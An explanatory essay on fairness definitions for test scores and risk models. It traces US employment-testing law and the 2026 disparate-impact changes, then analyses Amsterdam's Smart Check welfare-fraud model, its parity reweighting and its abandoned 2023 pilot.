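Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service called a test biased if predictions based on everyone's results were consistently too high or too low for one group. Her standard is close to calibration within groups. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. Robert Guion, writing about employment in 1966, thought it unfair when people equally likely to succeed in a job had unequal chances of getting it. The case for a single cut-off on risk is based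 on much the same idea.

In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that a test could satisfy Cleary's definition and still select too few people from the lower-scoring group. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed instead that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group, as the 1989 committee later did. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, another rule under which selected people would succeed equally often in every group.

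Applied to the carpenters, with the white results unchanged, these rules would pass very different numbers of Black workers.

| Rule | Black carpenters who pass, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 |
| Linn: those who pass are equally often good workers | Probably fewer than 13 |
| Thorndike: number passing is proportional to number of good workers | 15 or 16 |
| Cole: good workers are equally likely to pass | About 31, by Gottfredson's estimate |

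Richard Darlington showed in 1971 why such rules conflict by comparing the correlation each requires between test scores and group membership. If G is the correlation between group membership and job performance, and r is the correlation between test scores and performance, Cleary's definition requires G/r and Thorndike's requires G. A third rule, that group should make no difference to the scores of people who perform equally well, requires G × r. A fourth, equal average scores, requires zero. With G at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the required correlations are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three rules agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is unrelated to group. The proofs that followed the COMPAS dispute 45 years later have the same exceptions.

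The formulas also show that, uncomfortably, Cleary's definition counts a larger gap between groups as fair when the test is worse. If r fell to 0.25, the required correlation with group would rise to 0.8.

In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick described several forms of parity, including what is now called equalized odds, and argued that such rules were unworkable and could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to state openly how much they valued each outcome, including greater opportunity for disadvantaged people, and then choose the policy with the best expected result. Kleinberg, Rambachan and their colleagues later gave similar advice. Work on formal definitions of fairness largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness.

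### The 1991 ban

Supporters of a 1990 civil rights bill put the committee's idea of fairness into the bill's legislative record. The president vetoed the bill, and when the wording became widely known, it strengthened the charge that the bill would lead to racial quotas. According to Gottfredson, that pressure led the sponsors of the 1991 bill to accept a ban on score adjustments.

The ban is now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code. It prohibits adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotion. This rules out within-group scoring, the committee's performance-based adjustment, and separate cut-offs for unadjusted scores. A combined list that used within-group scores to decide whom to refer would probably be unlawful too.

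The U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 99-20* (1999) reproduces the December 1991 notice that ended within-group scoring immediately. States could keep using the test with unadjusted scores, though the department advised them to consider other evidence, such as past job performance. The department had earlier proposed suspending the test for about two years while it did more research, but many of the 1,523 responses opposed that plan.

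After the ban, employers were still under pressure to equalize results, because they could be sued over unequal results from unadjusted scores. The same 1991 law wrote the disparate impact rule into statute. Under that rule, a test that produces unequal results is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an employer can be liable for refusing a suitable alternative.

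Some looked for ways to change the test instead. Under a legal settlement in the 1980s, Illinois had already begun choosing questions for its insurance licensing exam that Black and white candidates answered correctly at similar rates. The 1989 committee reported that this method narrowed the gap only modestly and warned that it could make a test less accurate. Others favored "banding", in which an employer treats scores as equal unless they differ by more than chance could easily explain. Gottfredson calculated that on one popular test, a band could include people at both the 50th and 84th percentiles. Choosing at random within such a band does little to equalize hiring, so supporters of banding usually wanted employers to favor the minority candidates in it.

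### US law in December 2026

The ban on adjusted scores and the rule on disparate impact are both still law, but the federal government has become less willing to enforce the disparate-impact rule. A 2025 executive order rejected much of disparate-impact liability. In June 2026, the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* announced a legal opinion against the long-standing guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Those guidelines, which several agencies share, treat a selection method with unequal results as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. The version for federal contractors in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, contains this rule.

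Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. A challenger must prove that the test directly caused the unequal results and identify an equally effective method whose results are less unequal. Mondaq reports that, under the opinion, aptitude tests would be presumed job-related and employers would be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job.

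Former leaders of the enforcement agencies dispute this. They say the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on unequal treatment and unjustified unequal results as compatible, according to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. A Justice Department opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't repeal a statute or bind the courts, so private lawsuits remain possible.

The agencies have begun to act on the opinion. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to finish withdrawing its own version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the *National Law Review*. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. These changes make it safer for employers to use unadjusted tests, but they do not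 lift the ban on adjusting scores by race.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes hiring software as high-risk, along with many systems used in education, policing and public benefits. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. They may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, subject to safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, guard against relying on it too heavily, and override it.

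Neither article requires a particular statistic to be equal across groups, so a developer could comply by improving the data or recalibrating the score. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring, until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### Law or statistics?

Test experts preferred unadjusted scores before the law required them. Professional standards published in 1985 endorsed Cleary's definition of bias, and many personnel psychologists attacked the 1989 report on technical grounds. The committee knew that the two kinds of fairness conflicted, estimated the loss of accuracy, and judged it worth accepting. Several critics thought it had underestimated how well the test predicted performance, and therefore the size of the loss. Better data could resolve that disagreement, but not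 the critics' other disagreement with the committee, over whether an employer may treat individuals differently by race at all.

US hiring law is also stricter than the statistical advice, because the 1991 ban makes no exception for recalibration. The GATB somewhat overestimated Black workers' performance, but lowering their scores to correct this would have broken the new law, as would raising them.

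Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, uses a hiring example to question whether fairness requires calibration. In the example, past discrimination has left 180 of 500 male applicants qualified for a job, but only 20 of 500 female applicants. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified people and 90% of unqualified people, whatever their sex. Of the applicants it considers qualified, 84% of the men are, but only 27% of the women. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that few people would call this unfair to the men or want the committee to favor men to even out the percentages. If so, it is hard to see why a score used in court must mean the same for every group to be fair.

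The example shows that people don't always regard unequal reliability as discrimination. It is less convincing about what to tell employers, because an employer choosing among the approved candidates would make better predictions if they knew about the difference. But US employment law doesn't let the employer act on that knowledge by preferring men.

The 1991 ban covers employment, so it can't be why hospitals, courts and child-welfare agencies leave their scores unadjusted. An employer who scored a hiring test separately for women and men, as Wisconsin does with its risk tools, would appear to violate the ban's text.

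## Amsterdam's welfare checks: a model retrained for parity

In 2023 Amsterdam tested a parity adjustment on people applying for welfare. Officials had chosen a fairness measure, retrained a model to meet it, and confirmed that it did so on earlier applications. When the city used the model on new applications, differences between groups reappeared, mostly in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the system.

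The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm that drew up risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how Amsterdam consulted outside experts, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. The city also gave journalists several versions of its model, known as Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzes how the model treated different groups. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the analysis uses totals that the city calculated.

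### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to an investigations department. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, and on better grounds, by having Smart Check do the first review instead of a caseworker.

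The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and its builders tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. The model labelled any application that scored above 0.56 "investigation-worthy". According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement worker then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and a third employee decided on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

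The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

### The share of a group wrongly flagged

Amsterdam judged fairness by the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 women and 40 of those flagged had done nothing to justify it, the figure for women was 4%. Officials chose this measure because needless investigations can harm people, and they wanted every group to bear that burden equally. They considered requiring flags to be equally reliable in each group, but thought this put the model's efficiency ahead of its effect on vulnerable people.

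The share of a group wrongly flagged is also easier to calculate than a false positive rate. The city needs only the results for flagged people and the size of the group, whereas for a false positive rate it would need to know how many of the people it never investigated were in the clear.

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

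| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, since a flag on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. The measures disagreed because the share of applicants who deserved an investigation differed between the groups; a similar difference in base rates caused the same conflict with COMPAS. The rates in the table imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% for Dutch applicants. To make flags equally reliable, Amsterdam would have had to flag more non-Dutch people or fewer Dutch people, which would have widened the gap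 that worried the city.

The city compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, which equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not deserve an investigation. For non-Dutch applicants that is 43.9% of 40%, and for Dutch applicants it is 25.9% of 53%, or 13.7%. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure down to 13.7% too, it would have met its own standard exactly, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still have faced a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for Dutch ones. The city's measure and the false positive rate give nearly the same comparison when few people in either group deserve an investigation, as is normal in Amsterdam, but the difference mattered in the data the city used to test the model.

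### Changing the weights

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the training data held 1,000 people with Western nationalities, 470 of them labeled "investigation-worthy", and 1,000 with non-Western nationalities, 600 of them given that label. The overall rate is 53.5%, and an analyst can weight the cases so that both groups have that rate.

| Training cases | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
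|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 470 | 1.14 | 535 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 530 | 0.88 | 465 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.89 | 535 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.16 | 465 |

These numbers are invented, but the city's weights moved in the same directions. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label. A model trained on that data is therefore less likely to assign a higher risk score to a trait, such as having had several addresses, merely because it is common among non-Western applicants.

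Reweighting uses nationality only in training. Separate cut-offs, like those tested in Johnson County, would have left the scores unchanged, but the city would have had to look up each applicant's nationality and hold people to different standards because of it, which Dutch law generally forbids. The drawback of reweighting is that the scores no longer reflect the records. If the records were right, the new model understated the risk of some non-Western applicants and overstated that of some Western ones. If past investigators had been too quick to find fault with migrants, the new scores may have been closer to the truth. The city could not tell from the data which was the case.

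On the earlier applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, and men were still at a disadvantage. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong had already been more likely to be flagged than other applicants who had done nothing wrong, and the reweighting widened that gap. The gap in how often flags were wrong also grew substantially.

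Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this last trade-off by describing it as mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility results don't imply that narrowing one gap must widen another, and a more accurate model can sometimes narrow several at once. In Amsterdam the trade-off was hard to avoid because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable, and a stricter standard for flagging them would tend to make those flags even more reliable.

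### The pilot

The city ran the new model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the summer of 2023. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had built the model to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

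Accounts of how the pilot worked differ. The Pulitzer Center says a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the comparison relies on caseworkers' earlier results, and some of the difference could come from a change in who applied.

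Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias".

### Did the adjustment fail?

It is tempting to conclude that the city corrected one bias and so created the opposite one. The evidence is weaker than that.

Much of the rise in investigations happened because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases deserved an investigation, so its scores were far too high for ordinary applicants. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44. If the true share among ordinary applicants was 7% instead of 50%, and they otherwise resembled the people in the training data, those odds have to be multiplied by 7/93, which gives a real risk of about 9%. Around nine in ten people just above the cut-off would then not have deserved an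 investigation. Recalibration or a higher cut-off could have fixed this, and Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher cut-off would have been easy to set. But the city would then have had to check its fairness measure again, because equal rates at one cut-off don't ensure equal rates at another.

The reweighting can't easily explain the reversal between men and women either. Nobody had adjusted the model for sex, and the reweighted model still left men worse off on the earlier applications. In the pilot, women were worse off instead, so something else must have changed, such as the mix of applicants or the way staff judged the flags.

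Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. That is a relative difference of 22%, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five even if the model's true error rate were the same for both sexes. If wrong flags were more common, the same relative difference would be stronger evidence of bias.

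Biased labels could also explain why the pilot, like the caseworkers before it, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. City staff decided whether the flags from both were justified. If they were quicker to find fault with men and foreign nationals, a flag on a woman or a Dutch national would more often count as a mistake, whether a person or a model had raised it. This is only a guess, but the city can't rule it out with a measure that relies on the staff's verdicts being correct.

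How the city collected its training data could have produced the first model's bias. Caseworkers had wrongly sent Dutch applicants for investigation more often than others. If they did so on weaker grounds, a larger share of the Dutch applicants they investigated would have done nothing wrong. A model trained only on investigated people would then have learned to treat traits common among Dutch applicants as signs of low risk. If those traits didn't indicate low risk among applicants in general, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

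### Why parity can be lost in use

Even without these problems, parity on past cases gives little assurance of parity on future ones. Imagine a model that flags applicants with either of two profiles, X and Y. On past applications, it wrongly flags 10% of non-Dutch applicants because of X and 5% because of Y. For Dutch applicants, the figures are 5% and 10%. The total is 15% for both groups, so the model passes the parity test. If profile Y becomes twice as common in both groups the next summer, the totals rise to 20% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones. The groups are then no longer at parity, even though the model and the risk associated with each profile haven't changed.

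An accurate score would remain accurate after that change. If 30% of people with profile Y deserve an investigation, a score of 30% is still right when there are more of them. This is an advantage of aiming for accuracy instead of parity, but a change in the law, in the questions on the form or in how staff apply the label can alter a profile's risk, and then calibration fails too. Smart Check was badly calibrated from the first day of its pilot. If the city had left the model unadjusted, it would also have flagged too many people, and it would have started with a model known to flag migrants wrongly more often.

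The adjustment made the result harder to interpret. With an unadjusted model, the city could have compared the scores with investigators' findings and corrected the scores. With the reweighted model, a mismatch could come from the weights, the training data or the new applicants, and the city had no simple way to separate these causes. According to the Algorithm Register, enforcement workers could see which data had led to a flag, but after the reweighting those reasons reflected the city's correction as well as the outcomes of past cases.

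### Who wanted to stop

Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not be certain the model wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to test and improve it. That was reasonable, given how much the faulty cut-off and the small numbers could explain. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and a former fraud investigator, had hoped the model would spare people needless checks. By 2025 he had ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

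The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent welfare clients, had opposed the system before any results came in. City staff first presented the plan in the fall of 2021. The council's objections led the city to use fewer inputs and leave out age, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) accurately credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but leaves out its main advice, which was to end the experiment.

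If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the council's figure, even a good model will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a model catches 60% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 18 correctly and about 49 wrongly. Sharing those 49 fairly between groups would not answer the council's objection to investigating so many people for so little.

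Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, objected to the reweighting. He warned that correcting for nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes, without anyone noticing. The wider gap for parents partly supports his warning, because the city had never checked that group. But caseworkers can also treat such small groups unfairly, and this is even harder to detect when nobody records how they decide.

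Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, made a similar point about the decision to stop. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. As in Allegheny County, the model should be compared with what people would otherwise have done. By that standard, the pilot gave the city no reason to continue, since the model led to more investigations and was hardly better at choosing them. But bias was a poor reason to prefer the old process, which was biased against the same groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, saw no contradiction, because the council had always said that the old process discriminated.

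The question of staff bias had come up before, in a letter from the city government answering the city council's request to explain how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). After the pilot, the city promised a report on human bias in the process, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said a colleague had suggested that the money could have paid for more personal contact with the people the city was trying to reach.

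### Dutch practice since the pilot

Amsterdam seems to have been unusual among Dutch agencies in retraining a model for parity. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in the public and semi-public sector for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. All compared selection rates between groups, and error rates where possible, but none reported using a method that adjusts a model to equalize them. Several were reluctant to use such methods or opposed them. The sample is too small to show that no one in the sector uses them.

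Weerts argues that equalizing error rates without finding out why they differ is often ineffective and can do harm. If a model predicts poorly for one group, better data may help. If the labels are unreliable, equalizing error rates may not help the right people, because the data don't show which labels are wrong. An agency can also close a gap by making more mistakes about the group that was better off, which helps nobody. Weerts wants agencies to look for the cause first. If people come under suspicion because they sent in the wrong documents, for example, clearer instructions could prevent the problem.

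Agencies could also investigate some people at random, which would have given Amsterdam training data representative of its ordinary applicants. Weerts finds that Dutch agencies increasingly do this, but inspectors dislike checking people whose applications are almost certainly fine. If 3% of applications deserve an investigation, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 of them and subject about 970 other people to an investigation just to improve the data.

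This preference for finding causes resembles the advice to leave scores unadjusted, but under Dutch law an agency can't defend unequal checks just because its scores are calibrated, so that a given score means the same in every group. Selecting someone for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows. An agency that selects one protected group more often than others in a comparable situation must show that its method serves a legitimate aim, works, and is necessary and proportionate. Weerts considers calibration less useful for this test than selection or error rates because it doesn't reveal who gets selected, though it can help explain a difference.

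Others want governments to stop scoring people for such checks altogether. In June, Amnesty International called for a ban on government risk profiling, and for agencies to stop using it in the meantime (Van Trigt, 2026). Van Trigt also notes that there is little evidence that risk profiling works. That criticism applies to Smart Check, which did little better than the caseworkers it was supposed to improve on.

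Even without risk profiling, unequal treatment can arise later in the process. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had received the analysis by December, and the social affairs minister wants a thorough investigation. Fairer screening might reduce the difference in how often people are fined, but it can't correct fines that are too harsh.

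De Zwart suggested that the city should instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. The national benefits office already uses an algorithm to offer help. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), since 2022 the algorithm has looked for parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that an adviser can help them report changes in time. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of them found by the algorithm. But in 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit found serious flaws in it. The court also warned that what parents told their advisers could end up in fraud investigations, because the staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. In December 2026 the office was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register.
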